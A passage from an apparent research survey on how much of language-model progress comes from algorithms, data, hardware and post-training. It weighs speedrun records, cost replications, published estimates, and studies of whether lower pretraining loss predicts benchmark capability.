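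Other research supports the general conclusion more strongly than the exact numbers. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review and small experiments by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest historical advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) also classifies many past improvements as scale-dependent.

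### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, which began in 2024, records progress with far fewer unknowns. Contestants try to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text in the shortest time, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model may have about 124 million active parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Every record-setting entry includes its architecture, time and training curve. The training data stay the same, so better data cannot explain the gains.

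Gundlach used AI models to estimate the number of operations in each record run and to sort the records by their main innovation. He checked a sample of the classifications himself. Architecture changes contributed the most. Training time fell almost exactly in line with the number of operations, and other factors, such as faster software, contributed only about 1.1-fold from 2024 to 2026.

The starting code already used Flash Attention and other efficient software, so there was little left to gain from improvements of that kind. For the earlier period, Gundlach compared the cost of training the largest GPT-2 in 2019, about $43,000 to $50,000, with the $672 that Karpathy paid to replicate it in 2024. Hardware had become about ten times cheaper per operation, and the replica needed about a third as many operations. Better use of the chips would account for the remaining factor of 2.1 to 2.5.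 Gundlach warns that some of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four, so the true contribution might be negligible or fairly large.

Treating the speedrun as a measure of progress since GPT-2, he finds a gain of about 30-fold between 2019 and 2026, or 1.6 times a year. He then multiplies this by roughly ten for better data and better use of it, based on the replications of GPT-2, which brings the total to about 300-fold, or 2.2 times a year. The data estimate is much less certain, because it depends on a single test and on guesses about how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

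For 2019 to 2023, the years that both analyses cover, the study of LSTMs and Transformers predicts a total gain of 2.85-fold, while the speedrun rate implies 6.8-fold. Their annual rates are close, at 1.6 times for the speedrun and 1.58 times for the study's models trained with around 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the study's rate covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the arrival of the Transformer. Gundlach suspects that his earlier study missed some innovations and that contestants have found tricks suited only to this contest. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work on larger models. The contest is also poorly suited to finding gains that grow with scale, because each track fixes the size of the model.

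### Matching GPT-2 for $73

Karpathy has since gone further with nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on the CORE tasks for $73. OpenAI's original run cost about $43,000, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this might break down as

600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (hardware-specific optimisation) × 8 (better data)

He offers this only as a plausible split and stresses that he has never trained a language model. The factor of 6 assumes that operations per dollar grew by 30% a year. Gundlach's comparison of the actual chips gives an increase of about 11-fold between 2019 and 2024 alone. Using 11 instead of 6 would reduce the combined contribution of algorithms, optimisation and data from 100-fold to about 55-fold. Either way, efficiency apart from cheaper hardware improved by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9 a year, well below most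 estimates for the whole field. But this comparison holds performance at the level of GPT-2, where changes that matter mainly at large scale contribute little.

### Amodei's estimate and Byrnes's objection

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving by a factor of about 4 each year. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Amodei describes frequent "compute multipliers" of about 1.2, some of about 2 and an occasional one of about 10. He says that his team's 2020 estimate was a factor of 1.68 a year, and that progress had probably sped up a lot since.

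Byrnes finds this hard to believe. Fourfold a year for seven years is about 16,000-fold, and he thinks the claim's wording implies at least 3,000-fold. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, total perhaps tenfold, or about 30% a year. His estimate allows two- to threefold for mixture-of-experts, under 1.5-fold for the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and another twofold for those they left out.

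He suspects that Amodei counted some gains twice. If a larger cluster uses its chips less fully and engineers fix this, Anthropic might count the fix as a 1.5-fold multiplier and also count all the new chips as extra compute. Likewise, engineers may have to adapt the training method before they can use a new chip's faster arithmetic on less precise numbers, and Anthropic might count the saving once as better hardware and again as a better algorithm. Outsiders cannot check either suspicion because Anthropic has not published its list of multipliers.

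These totals may overstate the disagreement. Amodei was guessing the rate in 2025, as a commenter pointed out, and he said it had risen. If it rose steadily from 1.68x a year in 2020 to 4x a year in 2025, the gain over five years would be about 120-fold. He also expressed his multipliers in dollars and complained that the 2020 figure left out "efficiency and hardware", so his 4x may include cheaper chips. Removing a hardware improvement of 30% a year would leave about 3x.

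Another commenter cited published models to argue that Byrnes's total for learning algorithms was too low. The comment, which Claude mostly drafted and the commenter revised, lists 15 methods used by DeepSeek and Moonshot that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. The commenter attributed a twofold gain to the optimiser Muon alone, which is the top of the range that other researchers have measured. Gundlach replied that his team knew of these methods but had set out to explain progress only up to 2023. The list shows that Byrnes's twofold allowance for everything else is a guess, but not how much the methods save in combination.

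The commenter's other evidence is that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, needed only about a tenth of the compute that two open model families from 2023 used to reach the same HellaSwag scores. Byrnes replied that Gopher may have had better data. DeepMind's collection held 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much as the open dataset that the other two families used. Since the more efficient model is the older one, the comparison shows how much developers differ but is weak evidence about progress over time.

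### Is most of the progress in the data?

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues that forecasters should treat data improvements separately from algorithmic ones. Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's larger dataset, which contains far more mathematics, code and exam-like questions. He expects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests. He also cites the revenue of the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, around $1 billion each, which shows how much developers value data but doesn't measure how much compute it saves them.

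Much of the dispute comes from different definitions of an algorithmic gain and different ways of measuring it.

| Source of the claim | Claimed gain | How the models are matched | What counts as an algorithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7 times a year, 2012–2023 | Loss on fixed text | Any saving beyond growth in parameters and tokens |
| Amodei, 2025 | About 4 times a year | Cost of reaching a given score | New architectures and more efficient running, perhaps also new chips |
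| Byrnes | About 10-fold in total since 2018 | Same performance | The core learning algorithm, without the Transformer itself, data, long-context methods or hardware-specific work |
| Byrnes's commenter | More than Byrnes allows, with no total | HellaSwag score, among others | New methods of all kinds, including rewriting training text with a model |
| Millidge | No figure; most recent progress is in data | Scores on benchmarks | Architectures, optimisers and training methods, without data |

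Data chosen to resemble the benchmarks raises scores much more than it lowers loss on general text. Millidge could therefore be right about recent benchmark scores even if data explains little of the 22,000-fold gain, which Ho and colleagues estimated from loss. Some readers took the remaining threefold gap in the first paper by Gundlach and colleagues as a limit on how much data could have contributed. A co-author rejected this reading in a reply to a repost of Millidge's essay, because the paper measured loss, not task performance.

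The boundary between data and algorithms is also unclear. A developer may filter web pages with a trained classifier or have a model write new exercises, and in either case a better algorithm produces the better data. Some of the commenters would count both methods as algorithmic progress.

Millidge proposed a direct test in which old and new recipes are each trained on both old and new data. Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of this test in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from a copy of GPT-2's Reddit-linked pages to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered collection of web text. Loss is not a fair way to compare models trained on different text, so Patel and Han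 compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

Over the six-year period, better data gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency, and better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Changing both together gave about a 15-fold gain, or 1.57-fold a year, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. Patel and Han describe the two effects as mostly independent because adding them explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores at one compute budget. Measured in compute, however, the effects overlapped considerably, as those of the Transformer's components did in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

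The 12-fold figure depends on the benchmarks. The Pile, a newer dataset rich in code, scientific papers and legal documents, did worse than the Reddit-linked pages, probably because such material helps little with simple questions in English. A programming test might reverse the order. The figure also depends on scale. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to help large models less, since these models have the capacity to learn from mediocre text, and a developer who discards too much has to repeat the remaining text. Gundlach and colleagues cite other researchers who compared datasets in runs of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. Those researchers claim a tenfold gain for their own filtered dataset but find most common web datasets within threefold of one another.

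The same experiment may understate the gain from model recipes, because it could not include improvements meant mainly to make large runs possible. Some changes to normalisation keep training stable in very large models, and newer forms of attention reduce the memory needed for long inputs. The old recipe works without these changes at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but at a scale where it fails altogether, no amount of compute would let it match the new recipe, so the compute multiplier is undefined.

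## Whether lower pretraining loss brings more capability

Patel and Han compared benchmark scores, but most of the compute multipliers described so far come from comparing recipes by loss. People use models to answer questions, write programs or work through problems, so a more efficient recipe helps them only if the lower loss comes with better results on such tasks. It usually does, but the size of the improvement varies enormously between tasks, and a change of training data can affect loss and task results very differently.

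### From compute to loss to score

Researchers can predict a model's task score directly by plotting the scores of small models against their training compute and extending the trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports that early attempts to do this often ran into noisy data. Many researchers now use a scaling law to predict the loss a training run will reach, then a second curve to predict the task score from that loss. The second curve is steadier than a direct plot against compute, because models with the same loss tend to score about the same, even if they differ in size and in how much text they were trained on.

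A score can't fall below zero or rise above 100%, so the second curve is often S-shaped. Suppose that accuracy on an invented task depends on the loss L as follows:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−20 × (2.0 − L)))

When the loss falls from 2.2 to 2.1, accuracy rises from 2% to 12%. The same size drop from 2.05 to 1.95 raises accuracy from 27% to 73%, but a drop from 1.9 to 1.8 raises it only from 88% to 98%. The table combines this curve with the old recipe from the earlier example, which had a floor of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.15.

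| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.408 | 0.03% |
| 10²³ | 2.201 | 2% |
| 10²⁴ | 2.055 | 25% |
| 10²⁵ | 1.951 | 73% |
| 10²⁶ | 1.878 | 92% |
| 10²⁷ | 1.826 | 97% |

A constant tenfold multiplier moves the developer down one row, which raises accuracy by 2 percentage points at 10²² FLOP, 48 points at 10²⁴ and 5 points at 10²⁶. On a harder task, whose midpoint is at a loss of 1.8 instead of 2.0, the same gain at 10²⁴ FLOP would raise accuracy from 0.6% to just under 5%. Knowing the multiplier therefore does little to predict how much a model will improve at a task unless one also knows where the model sits on that task's curve. Near the middle of the curve, an error of 0.01 in the predicted loss shifts the predicted accuracy by 5 points.

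### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The model trained with 10²² FLOP would probably answer none of 1,000 questions correctly on this invented task, while the model two rows further down the table gets a quarter of them right. Researchers call an ability emergent when small models perform at or near chance and larger ones do much better. The 2022 paper *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* made this pattern well known.

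Guessing hides the start of the rise even better. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, use an S-curve with a floor γ for the score that random guessing would earn:

accuracy = γ + (1 − γ) × (the S-curve)

With four answer options, γ is 25%. On the invented curve, a model with a loss of 2.2 would score 26.3%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves a score by about 1.4 points, so the researcher could not tell this model from one that answers at random.

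Critics replied that such jumps can come from the metric. Suppose a test counts a ten-token answer only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the score is p¹⁰. As p rises steadily from 70% to 95%, the score goes from 3% to 60%. A test that gave credit for each correct token would show the same model improving gradually. Plotting ln(accuracy/(1 − accuracy)) instead of accuracy also turns the S-curve into a straight line, so nothing special happens to the model at a loss of 2.0.

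Models can get better at a task before their accuracy rises. In *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), for example, models with the Mamba architecture never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Yet their loss on the correct answers fell along a smooth curve, as it did on tasks they could do.

A smoother metric does not always remove the jump, however. Lourie and colleagues cite later work on abilities that remain "stubbornly emergent" after a change of metric. Loss on the correct answer also omits the probabilities of the wrong answers, which help determine a multiple-choice score. A model that becomes more familiar with a subject may give more probability to both the right option and a tempting wrong one, and its accuracy will not improve until the right one is more probable. The all-or-nothing score is the relevant one for a user who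 needs a program that runs, and in that sense the jump is real even if the underlying learning was gradual. A forecaster with access only to small models has to measure the gradual improvement and then guess at what level the task becomes possible.

### Equal loss on the same data

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether models with equal loss have equal ability. They collected over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Some came from public models, and others from their own Transformers and Mamba models of up to about 420 million parameters. Mamba does without the Transformer's attention mechanism and carries information forward in a running state. Their measure of ability was the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, with no fine-tuning and no worked examples in the prompt. For each training set-up they fitted

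task loss = K × (L − E)^κ + E_task

where L is the loss on general text, E and E_task are the two floors, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. They then changed one ingredient at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on the old curve.

Changing the model size, context length, learning rate or learning-rate schedule did not visibly move the curve. Changing the tokenizer or architecture moved it slightly, and changing the training data moved it a lot. The table gives losses for their larger models after about 8 billion tokens.

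| Training data | Architecture | General text, average | MMLU answers | HellaSwag answers | Five tasks, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.01 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Transformer | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.51 | 3.23 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Transformer | 3.41 | 4.46 | 3.26 | 4.68 |
| C4, a filtered web collection | Mamba | 3.61 | 5.04 | 2.94 | 4.75 |
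| C4, a filtered web collection | Transformer | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 4.78 |

When trained on the same data, the two architectures differ by at most 0.16 in average task loss, while changing the data moves the average by up to 0.87. The architectures match less closely on individual tasks. After training on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba had a loss of 5.27 on ARC-Easy, the simpler companion to ARC-Challenge, and the Transformer had a loss of 5.73. That gap is twice the one between the Transformer trained on FineWeb-Edu and the Transformer trained on the Pile.

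In their later study of small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues named this relation the perplexity-capability correspondence. Under this correspondence, models pretrained on the same data have equal capabilities if they have equal perplexity. They tested it on their Transformers with normalisation before or after each operation. On several tasks easy enough for tiny models, accuracy followed the same trend against loss in both versions.

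In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) found a similar pattern in models whose training text did vary. They were studying how to keep training when fresh text runs out, using models with 14 to 600 million parameters. In some runs they repeated documents for up to 64 passes. In others they added up to 16 paraphrases of each document, which they had a small language model write as questions, tables and other formats. Average accuracy on five language tests followed one curve against held-out loss, whether the extra text came from repetition or paraphrasing. Models this small score close to zero on harder tests, such as GSM8K (mathematics) and HumanEval (programming), so the researchers measured bits per byte on the correct answers and again found a single curve.

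Qin and colleagues conclude that validation loss predicts capability whatever the training setting, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. All the training and held-out text came from one collection, Dolma-3, or from paraphrases of it. The documents varied in style but hardly in subject, so the result is little evidence about what happens when a developer adds a trillion tokens of mathematics.

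### Equal loss on different data

In the table above, the models trained on the Pile have the lowest average loss on general text, but those trained on FineWeb-Edu do much better on the five tasks, mostly because of MMLU. On HellaSwag, however, the models trained on C4 have the lowest loss.

Changing the text used to measure loss can even reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues reanalysed published results for models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, a more varied collection. When they measured loss on C4, the two groups of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured the same models' loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models scored much higher on HellaSwag than RedPajama models with equal or lower loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, RedPajama models scored higher than C4 models at equal loss on C4, but lower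 at equal loss on code. RedPajama contains a lot of code, which probably made its models better at predicting code without helping them much with everyday English.

Ge and colleagues plotted the scores of open models against their loss on text from the benchmarks. Some models with the same loss scored differently on MMLU and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. But those models also differed in architecture, size and training method, so the comparison cannot show that training data caused the gap. They also trained two series of models with the same architecture, each on a different mixture of web text, code and mathematics. At equal compute, the series scored differently on HellaSwag and BBH. This experiment matched compute rather than loss, so it shows only that compute alone is not enough to predict a score.

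Their explanation for the mismatch is that an average loss gives every token equal weight, while a task may depend on only a few. Suppose 5% of the tokens in a text are results of calculations. One model has a loss of 2.0 on every kind of token. Another has a loss of 1.0 on the results and 2.05 on everything else. Both average 2.0, but the first typically gives the correct result a probability of about 14% and the second about 37%. A developer who adds worked mathematics to the training data could turn the first model into the second without changing the average.

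Ge and colleagues therefore trained a scoring layer to weight each token by its importance to a task. They used 550 sample texts and the benchmark scores of more than 50 open models. The weighted loss predicted the scores of larger models with a mean squared error of around 10⁻³, or a typical error of about three percentage points. The weights came from fitting benchmark scores, so they help forecast those benchmarks but may not identify the tokens that matter for a new task.

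### Why most tasks failed to scale predictably

Critics of loss-based prediction are most likely to cite Lourie and colleagues' finding that only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) from an earlier study improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend.

A task counted as "predictable" only if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so that a researcher could extend the line to larger models. A task that followed an S-curve exactly would not count, even though any two models with equal loss would score the same on it. The 39% therefore measures how often a simple extrapolation would work. The share of tasks on which equal loss means equal ability could be considerably higher.

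Some of the irregularity also comes from how researchers run the tests. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tasks, and three of the tasks behaved differently in each. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the study that offered fewer answer options but improved cleanly in the other. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in one study but not in the other, whose models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better methods may make more tasks predictable.

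### Higher loss and better results

The correspondence between perplexity and capability concerns models straight after pretraining, but users get models that have been trained further. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) tested whether the base model with the lowest loss is also the best one to fine-tune. They pretrained groups of models that differed only in how strongly weight decay shrank their parameters, then fine-tuned each model on a range of tasks and tested it on those tasks. The table compares the weight decay settings that gave the lowest pretraining loss with those that gave the best average results on six step-by-step reasoning tasks.

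| Model | Tokens per parameter | Weight decay with lowest loss | Weight decay with best fine-tuned results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, the model with the lowest loss was not the best one after fine-tuning. The contrast is greatest in the overtrained group, where the loss was 2.609 with a weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0, but both models with higher loss did noticeably better after fine-tuning. On the example curve with a floor of 1.7, the difference between 2.609 and 2.706 corresponds to about a factor of two in compute. Judged by loss, the recipe with a weight decay of 1.0 would seem about half as efficient as the one with 0.1, even though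 its fine-tuned model was better.

Han and colleagues suggest that stronger weight decay makes a base model easier to adapt. In their experiments, it reduced overfitting and made it easier for a simple classifier to identify a text's topic or sentiment from the model's internal state. They have not shown that either effect causes the better results. Models with lower loss still tended to get better results, and each group contained at most ten models. The researchers also expect that, for very large or heavily overtrained models, the benefit of a markedly lower loss may outweigh that of adaptability.

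In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) report a mismatch between loss and benchmark scores that appears even without fine-tuning. Their architecture, Keel, normalises after each main operation, as the original Transformer did, but gives extra weight to the signal that bypasses the operation, which keeps training stable in very deep networks. They trained Keel and an ordinary Transformer, each with about 3 billion parameters, on the same 250 billion tokens. At the lowest of three learning rates, Keel had a slightly higher training loss but a better average score on 14 benchmarks, 50.5 against 49.5.

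That is weak evidence against relying on loss. The one-point lead comes entirely from four multiple-choice tests, and Keel did worse on several others. Keel's main advantage is tolerating higher learning rates, and at the highest of the three it led by 55.5 to 52.3. In separate runs on FineWeb-Edu, where Chen and Wei tuned the learning rate for both architectures, Keel had a lower final loss and a better average score.

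Chen and Wei's comparison of two ordinary Transformers of equal size is more telling. The wide, shallow model had a clearly lower training loss than the narrow, deep one, but their average scores were nearly the same, at 52.2 for the wide model and 52.3 for the deep one. The wide model was about a point better on simple language tests such as HellaSwag, and the deep one was nearly three points better on GSM8K. Depth may help with problems that take several steps, which make up too little of the training text to affect the average loss much. But the deep model was also trained with twice the peak learning rate. When Chen and Wei trained the deep design at the wide model's rate, it averaged only 49.4, so the learning rate, rather than the network's shape, may explain some of the apparent mismatch between loss and scores.

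### What each study held fixed

These results conflict much less once one compares what the researchers kept the same and when they measured ability.

| Study | What varied | What stayed the same | Measure of ability | Did loss determine it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | Architecture, size, tokenizer, training settings | Training data | Loss on correct answers | Nearly, on average |
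| Qin and colleagues | Repetition or paraphrasing, model size | Source of the text | Accuracy, or bits per byte on correct answers | Yes, on average |
| Ge and colleagues, open models | Data, architecture, size, training method | Text used to measure loss | Accuracy | No |
| Han and colleagues | Weight decay | Data, architecture, model size | Results after fine-tuning | Often not |
| Chen and Wei | Architecture or shape, sometimes learning rate | Data, number of parameters | Accuracy without fine-tuning | Not always |

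The two findings on weight decay can both be true, although they appear to conflict more sharply than the others. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that weight decay made no difference, but they tried only 0.033 and 0.1, did not fine-tune, and measured loss on the answers. Han and colleagues found their effect at values of 0.3 and above, after fine-tuning.

Chen and Wei's results are harder to explain, because their data stayed the same and they did not fine-tune. Mayilvahanan and colleagues allow for such exceptions, citing earlier work in which models that grew deeper during training, starting from a smaller model's layers, had an unusual relation between perplexity and accuracy. The growing models tested by Chen, Vegesna and colleagues use a similar method, so the multipliers measured on loss may not apply exactly to task performance. Changes to depth are worth testing directly on reasoning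 problems even when the training data are identical.

### Gains from the model and gains from the data

If two recipes use the same data and the same curve links their loss to accuracy, the compute multiplier for loss is also the multiplier for accuracy. On the invented task, both recipes reach 50% accuracy at a loss of 2.0, so one that needs a third of the compute to reach that loss also needs a third of the compute to reach 50% accuracy. This holds for any curve that keeps rising as loss falls, however sudden the rise, so a developer can know that a new architecture is three times as efficient without being able to predict its benchmark scores.

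Changing the data can shift the curve that relates loss to accuracy. Suppose new data leave the scaling law for loss unchanged but let the model reach 50% accuracy at a loss of 2.1 instead of 2.0. On the example scaling curve, the old recipe needs 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach 2.0 and 4.5 × 10²³ to reach 2.1. The new data therefore cut the compute needed for 50% accuracy almost sevenfold, even though the multiplier for loss is 1. The multiplier for loss can also overstate the gain. If new data cut the compute needed to reach any given loss tenfold, but the model now has to reach a loss of 1.9 for 50% accuracy, the developer needs about 1.5 times as much compute as before.

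An efficiency claim is therefore more informative when the developer separates changes to the data from changes to the model. The NanoGPT speedrun keeps its training data fixed, so its gains in loss should mostly improve results on simple tasks at the same scale. Meta, Moonshot and Magic each changed data and model together, and in a comparison with another company's model, the data differs too. Their multipliers need support from task results, ideally from base models given the same post-training. Magic's brief reinforcement-learning check did not meet that condition.

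The case that lower loss brings more capability is stronger for optimiser gains than for data gains, but it has less direct evidence than it appears to. Mayilvahanan and colleagues meant to compare Adam with AdamW, but most of the Adam runs failed to converge and were excluded, so they ended up testing AdamW with different settings. None of the studies in the table compares AdamW with Muon. A new optimiser may also come with a different weight decay, as Lion did when Wen and colleagues compared it with AdamW. A given weight decay has different effects in the two optimisers, but a developer who tunes each for the lowest loss could still end up with base models that differ in how well they fine-tune. A short fine-tuning test on both models would show the difference.

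All of the controlled experiments are also far smaller than frontier training runs. Chen and Wei's longest run, with 3 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, used about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, around one two-thousandth of the compute for the largest Llama 3 model. The largest model in the weight-decay study used about a tenth of that. The 420-million-parameter models behind much of the evidence for the correspondence used about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and the largest Llama 3 model used nearly two million times as much. Models of this size can answer short questions and pick the likelier ending of a passage, but they cannot do a programming job that takes a person several hours, so nobody has used them to test whether equal loss means equal ability on such work.

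## What post-training adds to a pretrained model

The language models people use for programming jobs of several hours have gone through post-training. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning can greatly raise a model's scores without changing the pretraining loss its developer reports. A compute multiplier calculated from that loss therefore misses a large part of recent progress. How well it predicts the finished model's performance depends on whether a better base model stays better after post-training.

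### Better scores at the same loss

During pretraining, every token of text gives the model something to learn from. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole attempt at a problem and, in mathematics or programming, software checks the result. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, use a common version that samples several attempts at each problem and gives each attempt a weight:

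weight = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of 16 attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each correct attempt has a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one has a weight of −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. This training doesn't reward the model for predicting web pages, so there is no particular reason to expect the loss on held-out text to fall.

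Longer reasoning at run time doesn't change a model's parameters. Suppose a model writes a working program on 20% of its attempts, and tests can identify a program that works. In ten independent attempts, the model would produce at least one working program 89% of the time, and its loss would be the same. A reasoning model can do something similar within one long answer by trying an approach, checking it and starting again. A developer who improved only these later stages would have a pretraining multiplier of 1, however much better the finished model became.

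### Post-training gains before reasoning models

Researchers can still express post-training gains in units of training compute if they match task scores instead of loss. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much more training compute the original model would have needed to reach the improved score for each of several techniques that predate reasoning models. Most gains were above 5-fold and some above 20-fold.

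| Technique | Equivalent gain in training compute | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Run-time compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Having a verifier choose the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
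| InstructGPT, a model fine-tuned on instructions and human preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

Many of these values are lower bounds. Toolformer's is based on the fact that it beat GPT-3, which had about 20 times the training compute. Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains can also be narrow, as in the InstructGPT row. Extra pretraining does little to teach a base model to follow instructions, so a technique that teaches this with little compute has an enormous multiplier on that task and none on many others.

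### Reasoning models as a tenfold gain

OpenAI's o1, which first appeared in September 2024, was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pretraining compute would have produced the same improvement. They fitted an S-curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided it by the compute of GPT-4o, which they thought was o1's base model. On GPQA Diamond, the gain was equivalent to about 9 times as much pretraining compute. Across several models and two further tests, both in mathematics, their central estimate was about 10 times, with a range of 1 to 100.

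The estimate may be too low, because the newer GPT models also had better recipes, which makes extra compute look more powerful than it is. Guesses about which model came from which add uncertainty. For example, Ho and Berg had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so comparing the two modes roughly separates the effect of training from the effect of longer answers. Ho and Berg found that the two effects contributed about equally. If the total gain were 10-fold, each would account for a factor of about 3. But extended thinking produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens, so about half of the gain came from extra compute that the user pays for with every question.

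About a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Scores barely rose on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, and on a test of creative fiction. OpenAI reportedly found little benefit for personal writing and editing. Reasoning training may help mathematics more because software can check a mathematical answer more easily than a story. But reasoning models also did well on AidanBench, a test of open-ended creative answers, so this explanation is incomplete. Most benchmarks have short, checkable answers, so the share of useful work that gains little from reasoning could be well above a tenth.

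Ho and Berg also suggest that reasoning was plausibly a larger advance than the Transformer, at least on these benchmarks. That comparison depends heavily on scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of about 26-fold from the Transformer in small runs and extrapolated a gain of several hundred-fold at frontier compute.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Until GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI had increased training compute by around 100 times with each whole-numbered GPT generation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a very large model from earlier that year, while outperforming it on many useful tasks.

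Developers had typically spent about a hundredth as much on post-training as on pretraining. Epoch AI gives a hypothetical example in which $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training produce a certain performance. New post-training methods could reach the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, reducing the cost of the final training run from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate that varies by benchmark. The example also leaves out the cost of experiments. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

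OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long, because experiments on a larger model are slower and OpenAI did not yet have enough suitable training problems. OpenAI also faced pressure from competitors. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the smaller October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

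In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow tested some observers' conclusion that larger pretraining runs had stopped working. The test fitted a trend to benchmark scores and compute for eight Llama 3 models, then extended it. GPT-4.5, with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, did at least as well as the trend predicted. One company's trend is an imperfect guide to another's models, but the result fits Epoch AI's account that pretraining still worked and post-training was the cheaper way to improve.

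### Whether a better base model keeps its lead

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every weight in the formula above is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16, while a model that solves it once in 100 has a 15% chance. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* describes the same effect in a simplified mathematical setting, where accuracy stays flat at first and then rises quickly as rewards become more frequent. A slightly better base model could therefore improve much more from the same training. But enough reinforcement learning might teach a weak model whatever it had missed in pretraining.

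Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with chess, where they could control all the data. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before moving, and applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was correct. From 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the group derived the law

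score = f(L) + g × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

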